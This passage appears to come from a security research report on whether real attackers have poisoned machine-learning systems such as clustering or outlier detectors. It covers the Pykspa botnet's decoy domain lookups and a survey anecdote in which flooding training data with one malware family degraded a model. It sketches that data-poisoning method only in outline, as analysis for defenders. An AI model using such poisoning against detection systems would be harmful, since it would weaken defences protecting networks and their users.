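The last case, from Chen and colleagues, is the closest to an attack on clustering. The Pykspa botnet looked up two sets of generated domain names along with harmless ones, much like the decoys in Chen and colleagues' own attack. But Pykspa's decoys may instead have been meant to expose analysts or make the botnet harder to shut down.

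This report therefore has no confirmed case of criminals poisoning a clustering algorithm, an outlier detector or a feature selection method. The search by Apruzzese and colleagues covered adversarial examples rather than poisoning, and the database may have gained cases since then. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited work by Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of evidence that any real intruder had used gradients in an attack.

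Poisoning could also go unrecognised. One respondent to the 2022 survey described a malware family that became so common in the training data that the new model did worse than the old one. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter, but an attacker could have caused the same result by adding many samples of that family to the data.
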